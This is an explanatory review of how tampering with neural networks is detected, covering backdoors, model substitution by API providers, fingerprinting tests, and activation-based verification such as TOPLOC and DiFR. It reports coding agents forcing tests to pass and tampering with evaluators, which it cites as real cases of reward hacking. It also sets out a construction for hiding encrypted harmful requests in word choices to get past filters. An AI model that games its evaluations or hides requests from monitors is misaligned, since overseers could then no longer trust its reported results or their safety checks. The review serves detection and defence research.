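# Checking a model's internal states instead of trusting its output, and whether this detects tampering

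## The argument for looking inside, and what counts as tampering

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. People who rely on a network usually see only the output, which they can check for correctness or compare with what they expected. But a network can return an acceptable answer even after someone has altered its input, weights or computation, and a test of the answer won't then reveal the change. Researchers in computer security and AI safety have therefore proposed checking the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to the answer. How much tampering this catches depends heavily on what was changed and on what the checker can compare those numbers with.

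### What a network computes, and what a check can see

A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, who study how a customer can check the work of a remote server, write the arithmetic of one unit as

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The aᵢ are the outputs of the units that feed unit j. The network multiplies each aᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function φ (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result, aⱼ, is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), which the next layer takes as its input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with every input. The trace is the list of all activations from one run on one input, and its last numbers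 are the output.

An output check, or black-box check, uses only what the model returns. An internal-state check uses activations, or quantities computed from the weights, either alongside the output or instead of it. Whoever runs an internal-state check must either hold the weights or persuade the party that holds them to provide the relevant numbers, which might be false.

### What tampering changes

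Tampering is a deliberate change to a model's input, its training data or weights, the computation a server runs, or the measurements people use to judge the model's work. These cases differ enough that a check suited to one can be useless against another.

An attacker who can alter only a model's input can still change its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The network itself is intact and still uses its original weights.

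An attacker can also tamper with a model earlier, by slipping doctored examples into the training data or editing the weights directly. Detection researchers have studied one version most, the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a pattern or a more abstract condition. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker poisons an image classifier so that it gives the attacker's chosen label to images containing a square of white pixels. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or the model's owner would soon notice something wrong.

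Backdoors dominate the experiments because a researcher who plants one knows exactly which inputs set it off, and so can count a detector's hits and misses. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings, and that backdoors serve as a stand-in. Researchers can so far only hope that success on planted backdoors will carry over to misbehaviour nobody planted.

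A remote server can also run a different computation from the one the customer paid for. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a provider can profit by answering some fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. No single response reveals the substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. At 11 of the 24 access points they tested, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

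Finally, tampering may alter the evidence about a network's work and leave the network itself unchanged. People often judge a system by indirect measurements, such as whether the program it wrote passes a set of tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it achieved a good outcome when it did not. Its example is a coding model that forces the tests to pass without completing the task.

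Work on coding agents has since produced narrower terms for the same thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests, stored reference files or expected outputs. Atinafu and Cohen's *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measures "evaluator tampering", in which an agent assigned to improve a machine-learning model raises the reported score by interfering with the scoring code. The wider category of reward hacking, exploiting a task's scoring by any route, has occurred in real evaluations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did it in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and in every run of one particular task from another set. In these cases, the model being examined is also the one suspected of producing the false result. Its activations can help detect this only if they carry some sign that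 the good result is false.

### The argument in steps

The case for looking inside goes as follows.

1. Different internal processes can give the same output.
2. A check that sees only that output cannot tell the processes apart.
3. Different processes leave different activations.
4. So a check that reads the activations can tell them apart.

Keenan and colleagues begin their argument with an image classifier that answers "airplane". The network may have responded to an airplane's ordinary visual features, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker chose as a trigger. If the picture does show an airplane, the label is correct either way, so comparing it with the truth doesn't reveal how the network arrived at it. An earlier paper, *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023), argues more broadly that a capable model may conceal some other goal even when its inputs, its outputs and the whole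 mapping between them look ordinary.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a small example of different processes producing the same output. A circuit receives three positive whole numbers a, b and c, and accepts them if max(a, b) equals max(b, c). Usually it accepts because b is the largest, so both maxima equal b. It can also accept because a equals c. The circuit accepts (2, 5, 3) for the usual reason and (5, 2, 5) for the unusual one.

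Almost by definition, checking a single output cannot reveal a hidden process that produces the same output as the honest one. Checking many outputs can reveal more, because the two processes may differ on other inputs.

The claim about activations can fail, as the little circuit shows. Its intermediate values are the two maxima, which are 5 and 5 for both (2, 5, 3) and (5, 2, 5). Someone who reads only those two values can't tell which reason applied, and would have to look at the three inputs.

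Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of methods for comparing networks, that when two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the discrepancy. But two models can also produce the same outputs with very different activations. Anchuri and colleagues rely on the first result. If a server ran a model that behaves very differently from the advertised one, its trace should differ too, and a customer can use that difference without knowing the right answer. However, the case that motivates looking inside is the one where the honest and tampered outputs are the same. The result does not guarantee that the activations differ in that case, so each type of tampering has to be tested experimentally.

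Another limit is that activations are only indirect evidence about the process that produced them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the current method of splitting a network's activity into parts identifies which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms are in the weights.

### Why a check needs a reference

Even if the activations differ, the conclusion does not follow from that alone, because an activation of 1.2 cannot be judged normal or abnormal without an expected value. Every internal-state check therefore compares the activations with a reference, and current methods use three kinds.

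One is a known model. The checker has the true weights, or a cryptographic commitment to them (a published code that fixes their values without listing them), and tests whether those weights would produce the trace on this input. Anchuri and colleagues' method works this way, as do re-run checks in general.

Another is a trusted set, meaning inputs on which the checker has good reason to think the model behaves normally. The checker then tests whether the activations on a new input resemble those on the trusted inputs. This is the usual setting for mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag an output that arose for unusual reasons without first having to explain those reasons. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* lists as an open question how to define a useful probability distribution over activations, which is in effect the question of how to define this resemblance.

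The remaining kind is a labelled concept. The checker gathers examples with and without some property, such as deception, and trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that detects the property from activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this monitoring to the content moderation systems that companies already run. A probe does not require the whole trace to look normal, but it can find only properties that someone thought to label.

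### A network with two units

A toy network shows how much the choice matters. It has two hidden units, with activations h₁ and h₂, and it accepts a document whenever its output, h₁ + h₂, exceeds 1. The first unit responds to a genuine signature. Someone has planted a backdoor that makes the second unit respond to a small mark in the corner of the page.

| Case | (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
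| Signed document, no mark | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Unsigned document with the mark | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 |
| Unsigned document with a crafted smudge | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Signed document, honest network with its units in the other order | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 |

The network accepts all four documents with the same score, so an output check that sees only the score has nothing to work with.

If the checker has a trusted set of properly signed documents, all with hidden values near (1.2, 0), then the marked document's values of (0, 1.2) stand out. The straight-line distance between the two points is about 1.7, larger than either activation. A probe for "genuine signature present" would read h₁ = 0, which contradicts the decision to accept. But re-running the same network on the same document gives (0, 1.2) again, so that check finds no tampering. The server ran the network correctly, and the backdoor is in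 the weights that the checker uses as the standard. Comparison with a known model finds this backdoor only if the known model is a clean copy from before the attack, which the recipient of a finished model often does not have.

The reverse is true when the server is dishonest. Suppose the provider skips the network and returns made-up hidden values of (1.2, 0) for an unsigned, unmarked page. These values look just like those of the trusted documents, but running the true weights on the page would expose the fraud immediately.

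With the smudge, the attacker has found a pattern of ink that looks nothing like a signature but drives h₁ to 1.2 and leaves h₂ at zero. An honest document produces the same hidden values, so anything calculated from them, whether a distance, a probe's reading or a more complex measure, will also be the same. No improvement to the detector can help at this layer. The two pages did differ as images, but so do any two honest documents. The checker would need a layer where the difference still exists and also looks suspicious. Keenan and colleagues warn that adversaries can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour while mimicking normal activation patterns.

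An attacker can also tamper with a part of the network that comes after the one the checker inspects. For example, the attacker could leave the hidden units alone and change the output rule to h₁ + 3h₂. A document with a faint mark that gives hidden values of (0, 0.4) would then score 1.2 instead of 0.4 and get through, even though its hidden values are the same as when the network rejected it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that in linear networks with two layers of weights, the same function can arise from different hidden activations, and the same hidden activations can support different functions.

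### Honest networks differ too

The last row of the table shows that an internal difference isn't proof of tampering, because the same values can mean different things in different networks. The row describes an untampered network whose units come in the other order, so that h₂ responds to the signature. On an honest document, this network produces (0, 1.2), the same values that revealed the attack in the first network.

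Honest networks can differ in much more than the order of their units. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyse, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. If Q is any invertible matrix (a linear transformation that can be undone), replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. The hidden activations, however, can change a great deal. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose a network that still solved a classification task even though its hidden activations for the task's items, plotted as points, formed an elephant.

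*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two non-linear networks that produce the same image of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional training. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image that is a complete record of what the network does. Because the input is only a position on a grid, one can also draw the behaviour of each hidden unit as an image, and these images are dramatically different in the two networks. Comparing the networks' internals would therefore reveal a large difference that even an exhaustive output check would miss, although nobody has tampered with either network.

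There are two partial ways around this. The first is that some honest networks have less freedom in their hidden activations than others. Braun and colleagues show that if a network's output must withstand small random changes to its weights, the pattern of similarities among its hidden activations has to reflect the task. Requiring robustness to noise in the input imposes no such constraint. The second is for the checker to use a measure that ignores harmless rearrangements. Klabunde and colleagues catalogue such measures by what they ignore, such as the order of the units or a rotation of the whole vector. However, these measures can also miss tampering. One that ignores the order of the units would accept the honest network in the table's last row, but on that single document it would also accept the backdoor, because it treats (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2) as the same. Comparing many inputs at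 once reduces the problem, since the same reordering has to fit all of them.

The cleaner solution, where available, is to compare a network only with itself or an exact copy. Even then, a mismatch justifies investigation but does not prove tampering. In their audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues note that an unstable service can behave differently without any switch of model. A fingerprint that matches another model supports the suspicion of a switch, but does not prove it or show what the operator intended.

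### How to score a detector

Internal checks rarely give certainty, so most return a score that is higher for more suspicious cases. Researchers usually measure how good these scores are with the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two tampered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each tampered input with each clean one gives six pairs. The tampered input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Roger and colleagues also use the AUROC, and note that it does not require choosing a threshold.

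Anyone who deploys the detector has to choose a threshold, which affects the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector in the example catches both tampered inputs but also flags one clean input in three. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags no clean inputs but catches only one of the two tampered ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be hard to use when tampering is rare. If a service handles a million honest requests and 100 tampered ones, a detector that catches 95 of the tampered requests and has a false-positive rate of 1% will have an AUROC of at least 0.94. It will also raise 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

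## What checking outputs alone can and cannot detect

A single answer may not reveal tampering, but a checker who chooses the questions can detect much more. Changing a network's weights usually changes its behaviour on many inputs besides the ones the attacker cares about. If the checker knows what the original model returned on some of those inputs, one different answer shows that something has changed. Since 2019, researchers have used this idea to build tests that catch most of the alterations they have tried, without reading the suspect model's activations.

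### Images on the border between two labels

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a company that has installed an image classifier on devices it no longer controls. The company can send a device an image and get back a label, without probabilities. The paper defines two models M and M′ as distinguishable if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for at least one input x. If the two return the same label for every possible input, no test of labels can separate them. The company can't try every input in practice, so it needs a small set that is likely to include one where the models differ.

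A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. A small change to the weights may change the label of an image near a border, but not of one deep inside a region. Le Merrer and Trédan call their test images markers, and their best method of making them borrows a technique for creating adversarial examples. It shifts the pixels of an ordinary image in the direction that most increases the model's error. They use the smallest shift that changes the label of enough images, which leaves those images just across the border, whereas an attacker would use a large shift to be sure of a wrong label. A second method adds small random amounts to every weight and keeps the ordinary images whose labels change. A third uses images of random black and white pixels, because training does little to determine where the borders lie among such images.

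The researchers altered three small networks that read handwritten digits in four ways: storing the weights at lower precision, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 more images, and embedding an ownership watermark. They also put a backdoor in a separate digit network. When they used ordinary images as markers, fewer than 2% changed label under any of the first four alterations, and some alterations went undetected after 100 queries. With border images, the share that changed label reached 79% for zeroed weights and 86% for the watermark on one of the networks. In the backdoored network, about 5% of ordinary images changed label, compared with about 45% of random-pixel images.

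If each marker changes label with probability p, independently of the others, s markers detect the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. For the backdoored network, ten ordinary images used as markers would detect the tampering about 42% of the time, and ten random-pixel images about 99.8% of the time.

Le Merrer and Trédan also tested five much larger image networks, but the only tampering they tried on these was setting weights to zero. Markers from the second method were up to 15 times as likely to change label as ordinary images, but neither revealed the smallest alteration. In one digit-recognition network, a slight change to the weights left accuracy at 98.49%, and they found no input that revealed the change.

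*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) instead uses test images on which the model's output is sensitive to changes in its weights. If a model with weights W gives output f(W, x) on image x, an attacker who changes the weights by a small amount Δw changes the output by roughly (∂f/∂W)·Δw. The checker does not know Δw, but can look for an image on which ∂f/∂W is large, so that most changes to the weights will show in the output. To make such an image, the method starts from a natural photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase ‖∂f/∂W‖², stopping before the picture looks odd.

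One image may not be enough to detect tampering, because if a unit's activation is zero on that image, small changes to the weights connected to it don't change the output. He et al. therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many units as possible. The owner has to read the intact model's activations to choose these images, but the test itself needs only outputs.

One of the models tested was a face recogniser with a backdoor that made it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the actor A.J. Buckley. Checking only the top label missed the tampering 5.93% of the time with one test image, 0.22% with two, and less than once in 10,000 tries with three. A compressed model was the hardest to detect. Checking one image missed it almost half the time, but checking eight cut the miss rate to 0.04%, which is the basis for the paper's overall detection rate of more than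 99.95%. The checker didn't need to know about the glasses, because planting the backdoor had also changed the network's outputs on other faces. *SDBF* (2025), a later paper on classifiers, reports that test inputs chosen because they are close to a decision boundary detect tampering better than those chosen by gradient.

### The same idea on language models

The 2019 tests assumed that an intact model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probability, so an intact model may answer the same prompt differently. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and adapted He and colleagues' method to test it. The method detected the tampering only 12–15% of the time with a single test prompt, and it also flagged intact models.

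Hu and colleagues' prompts detected the tampering 42–89% of the time. They search for prompts for which the intact model's next token is nearly certain, but a small change to the weights would sharply alter that certainty. With five such prompts, they detected at least 96% of alterations, including backdoors, ordinary retraining and compression, across five models of up to 8 billion parameters. False-positive rates were 0.54% or less. The method requires more queries, up to 100 for each prompt.

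*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The owner records the 50 tokens that the intact model is most likely to produce after each test prompt, and any other token raises an alarm. Five prompts caught at least 99.2% of alterations, again including backdoors. The prompts look like gibberish, though, so a dishonest server could recognise them and answer them with the original model. With more natural prompts, the detection rate in one test fell to 93.4%. Bai and colleagues also let an attacker train the altered model on leaked test prompts. Leaked prompts used one at a time soon detected nothing, while prompts that had stayed secret still worked fairly well.

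Both methods require the original weights to prepare the test. Le Merrer and Trédan have since worked with others on tests that need only an earlier record of the same service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x", request a single token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities of the candidate tokens with earlier averages. The test achieved an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five models. It could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and changes the weights much less. Over more than four months of monitoring 189 commercial access points, they found 37 suspected changes. They wrote to four providers about some of these, and none confirmed a change. The test needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the access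 points they could reach on one large marketplace supplied.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts at the border, where two tokens tie as the most likely to come next. Even when the server is set to always choose the most likely token, rounding and small variations between runs make it return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the server then returns only one of them. They prove that as the randomness setting approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the prompt has a tie, and falls to zero if one token is clearly the most likely.

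Their method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes across 53 commercial access points. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model twice the size.

Ordinary use is a much weaker test. Chauvin and colleagues mention that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Output checks can often catch tampering when the checker has a good reference and chooses the inputs well, but people who simply read the answers are likely to miss it.

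### What the tests depend on

All of these tests compare a model with a trusted version or with its own past. A record of past answers can show that a service changed after the record began. But like the re-run check on the toy network, these tests miss a backdoor that the reference already contains. Token-DiFR, which compares a server's tokens with those from a trusted copy run with the same random seed, also needs that copy to have the right weights.

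Output tests also rely on the server treating test queries like any others. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), consider providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model, or that mix its replies with those of a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore judges output tests by their accuracy, the number of queries they need and their robustness to dishonest providers. It also measures how detection varies with the share of replies that come from a compressed model.

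Lastly, the tampering must affect at least one of the chosen inputs. The tests above caught backdoors through the side effects of planting them. Suppose an attacker manages to avoid side effects, so that the model differs from the original only when the trigger is present. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, p is then just the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If that share is one in a billion, a million random tests find the trigger with probability

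1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. A 99% chance would take about 4.6 billion tests.

Real triggers can be far rarer than that. If the trigger is one particular sequence of five words, and each test is five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, then one test in 10²⁰ contains it. Even when a test contains the trigger, the checker still has to recognise the response as wrong. Without a clean copy of the model to compare against, a deliberate security hole in code can look like an ordinary mistake.

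Choosing inputs near a border does not solve this, since a backdoor without side effects leaves the other borders where they were. How close real attackers can get to avoiding side effects entirely is partly an empirical question, and most of the backdoors in these experiments came from fairly ordinary retraining. But cryptographers have constructed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test of outputs can find, even if it can compare them with the clean model's outputs.

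### Whether a model reacts to changes in its own text

The model's own reaction might also reveal tampering. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so someone who controls the computer can change that text partway through. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this on 19 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each time a model wrote "the" while answering a simple factual question, a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Each model went through 10,100 trials, covering every combination of 100 questions and 101 substitute words.

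One of Cetoli's two measures of the reaction was surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token it produced. Cetoli averaged this over the eight tokens after each swap and subtracted the average for an untouched answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54. A difference of 0.54 means that a typical token after a swap had about 58% of the probability of a typical token in the untouched answer.

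For the other measure, a panel of three language models read the replies. Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B, for example, attributed the stray "scarf" to its own playfulness. Models with a larger rise in surprisal did not comment more often. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise of only 0.18, did so in 46%.

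A model's own comments are therefore a poor way to detect tampering, at least in these models, none of which is at the frontier. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a checker has to examine internal states. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, which any reader would notice. Token probabilities are also part of the output when a server supplies them, and Cetoli describes the benchmark as black-box. Higher surprisal does not mean that a model has recognised interference, since an odd word makes the following text harder to predict whoever put it there. Some of the rise may also come from the position of the swaps, because Cetoli compared the tokens after each swap with the average of a whole clean answer.

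### Filters that cannot see inside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a theoretical case for access to a model's internals. They study filters, separate programs that try to block harmful requests before they reach a language model or harmful answers after they leave it. Designers may query the model while building a prompt filter, but the filter in use cannot see the model's weights. The main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of malicious prompts that make it produce harmful output. No filter much faster than the model can tell these malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

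The construction hides a request in the choice of words:

1. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose among likely words. The attacker runs the same program, but replaces the random bits with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key.
2. The encrypted bits look random, so the prompts look like innocent ones.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
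4. A filter without time to solve the puzzle sees only an ordinary prompt.

The puzzle has to be quick to set and slow to solve. Ball and colleagues use one in which the solver must compute r^(2ᵗ) modulo n (the remainder after division by n), where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times. Whoever set the puzzle knows the primes and can get the answer faster by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

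With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow way takes ten squarings modulo 33 and gives 16. The quick way reduces the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 to get 4, then computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the attacker can make the difference in computing time as large as they like. The theorem assumes that such time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that there is no shortcut without the primes.

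This result does not cover filters that can use as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues prove two further results for those filters, in which the model cooperates with the attacker either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public one. Under common assumptions about encryption, no efficient filter can detect the malicious prompts in these settings, even if it is more powerful than the model. Such a prompt works much like a backdoor trigger that looks different every time.

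Ball and colleagues prove that for every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter on answers can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, provided it cannot consult the standard. The standard is odd because it counts an answer as harmful when decoding it reveals a hidden harmful message. They intend it to represent cases where nobody can easily foresee an answer's consequences, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

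Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no external filter can be guaranteed to work on every possible model. The theorems do not show that any model in use behaves like the constructed ones, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge are contrived. They respond that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts.

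A filter on answers could still block a plainly dangerous reply, because in the main construction the model decodes the request hidden from the prompt filter and then answers it openly. The theorems also do not prove that access to the weights would be enough to detect the hidden request. A checker with that access might find the decoding routine, or see the decoded request in the activations, but Ball and colleagues give no method for doing either.

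## Re-running the computation and comparing activations

A customer who pays a provider to run a known model can check the work by having someone else run the same model on the same input and comparing the activations. The model's true weights give the expected value of every activation. The provider's activations will differ from these values if it swapped in a smaller model, secretly added an instruction to the prompt, or stored the weights with fewer digits to save money.

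Re-running a language model to check a reply takes less time than generating the reply. The server generates its reply one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each. The checker already has the finished reply and can process all of it in a single pass, known as prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

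Rounding makes it difficult to compare activations exactly. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics processors (GPUs) and different software add in different orders, and a busy server may change the order from one minute to the next. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and still gave 80 different replies. A check that required identical activations would therefore reject honest servers. An ordinary cryptographic hash of the activations has the same problem, because changing one digit completely changes the hash.

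### TOPLOC: keeping only the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with rounding by comparing only the activations that rounding affects least.

1. The server runs the model as usual. It records the last hidden layer's activations once for the prompt and then once for every 32 new tokens.
2. From each recorded vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps the 128 that are largest in size.
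3. It packs these values and their positions into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and sends it with the reply.
4. The verifier puts the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model in one pass and finds its own 128 largest activations at the same points.
5. It compares the two sets and rejects the reply if they differ by more than rounding could explain.

Small activations are poor evidence because many are the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and most of that difference can be rounding error. Ong and colleagues measured this effect on the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies by comparing each activation's exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size as a power of two. The exponents matched between the two runs for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations and 91.5% of all 4,096. About 16,000 of the 8.2 million exponents differed by 100 or more.

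The packing step uses the fact that k points determine a polynomial with k coefficients. Suppose the server keeps two activations, 3 at position 2 and 9 at position 5. The line through these points is y = 2x − 1, so the server sends only the coefficients 2 and −1 and doesn't need to send the positions. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 2 and 5 puts those positions into the formula and recovers 3 and 9. A verifier who finds a large activation at position 4 instead gets 7, which is unrelated to the server's activation there and will probably fail the comparison. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic with remainders so that the polynomial adds no rounding errors. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and two more bytes record the divisor. Storing the whole layer for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, about a thousand times as much.

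The verifier first counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas, which hold the remaining digits. For models running in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, it rejects the reply if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 units or a median above 8.

| What the server did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
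|---|---|
| Ran the right model, on any tested mix of GPUs and software | 28 at most |
| Added an instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| Added an instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | 74 at least |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 at least |
| Ran a different model | 125 at least |

TOPLOC also caught servers that used 16-bit numbers where the verifier expected 32-bit ones. The exponents could all match, but the mantissas differed by at least 27,892 on average, against a limit of 256. TOPLOC made no errors in any of these tests. Ong and colleagues set the limits after looking at the same error statistics, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, though the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They also report that 8-bit numbers are only narrowly distinguishable from 16-bit ones, and that slight fine-tuning or small edits to a prompt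 are much harder to detect.

### Comparing tokens or comparing activations

Karvonen and colleagues tested two methods for detecting these smaller changes, one that uses only tokens and one that uses activations. Both require the verifier to have the model's weights.

Token-DiFR checks the reply itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the server picks a token partly at random. Many servers do this by adding random noise, scaled by a setting called temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the server and the verifier agree on the seed, the verifier can work out which token the server should have chosen.

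Suppose the totals for three candidate tokens are 2.40, 2.35 and −1.00. An honest server should return the first. Rounding might explain the gap of 0.05 if it returns the second, but almost certainly not the gap of 3.40 if it returns the third. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens, after capping the largest. With an honest server, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The server sends nothing extra, and by this report's definitions Token-DiFR is an output check, although the verifier has to run the whole model.

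Activation-DiFR compares the last layer's activations for each token. To avoid sending thousands of numbers per token, the provider multiplies its activation vector a by a random matrix P and sends the much shorter vector Pa. The verifier computes its own activation vector â, multiplies it by the same P, and measures the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖. Random projection approximately preserves distances, so vectors that were far apart usually stay far apart.

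The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs from more than one type of GPU. The attention cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9993 with 300 tokens | 0.9997 with 2 tokens |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 0.9976 with 3,000 tokens | 0.9982 with 8 tokens |
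| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.77 with 10,000 tokens | not designed to check this |

Internal states carry more evidence than outputs here. A compressed model usually chooses the same token as the original, and a matching token gives no evidence of compression, but the activations behind it still differ slightly. The advantage shrinks a little under a stricter measure that counts only thresholds with false-positive rates below 1%. Token-DiFR then scores 0.977 for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens, and Activation-DiFR scores 0.985 with two.

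Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues compared how many bytes per token the two methods needed to reach 0.999 on the stricter measure with the 8-bit cache. When the server and verifier used the same type of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes and TOPLOC needed 0.56. When the server used an older type of GPU than the verifier, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32.

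That jump shows how much the results depend on what counts as honest. One widely used software library ran Qwen3-30B-A3B so differently from other libraries that its honest replies looked about as suspicious as replies made with the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main results and note that users must decide which differences they will accept. Differences between machines can also inflate a detector's score. Activation-DiFR appeared to detect a wrong random seed with an AUROC of 0.87, although the seed has no effect on the activations for a given text. On the stricter measure, the score fell to 0.51, which is close to guessing.

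They also used Token-DiFR on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, the server adds no noise, so nobody has to share a seed. Groq's replies were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference and is hardly tampering. A dishonest service could pass this test by behaving honestly only when a customer sets the temperature to zero.

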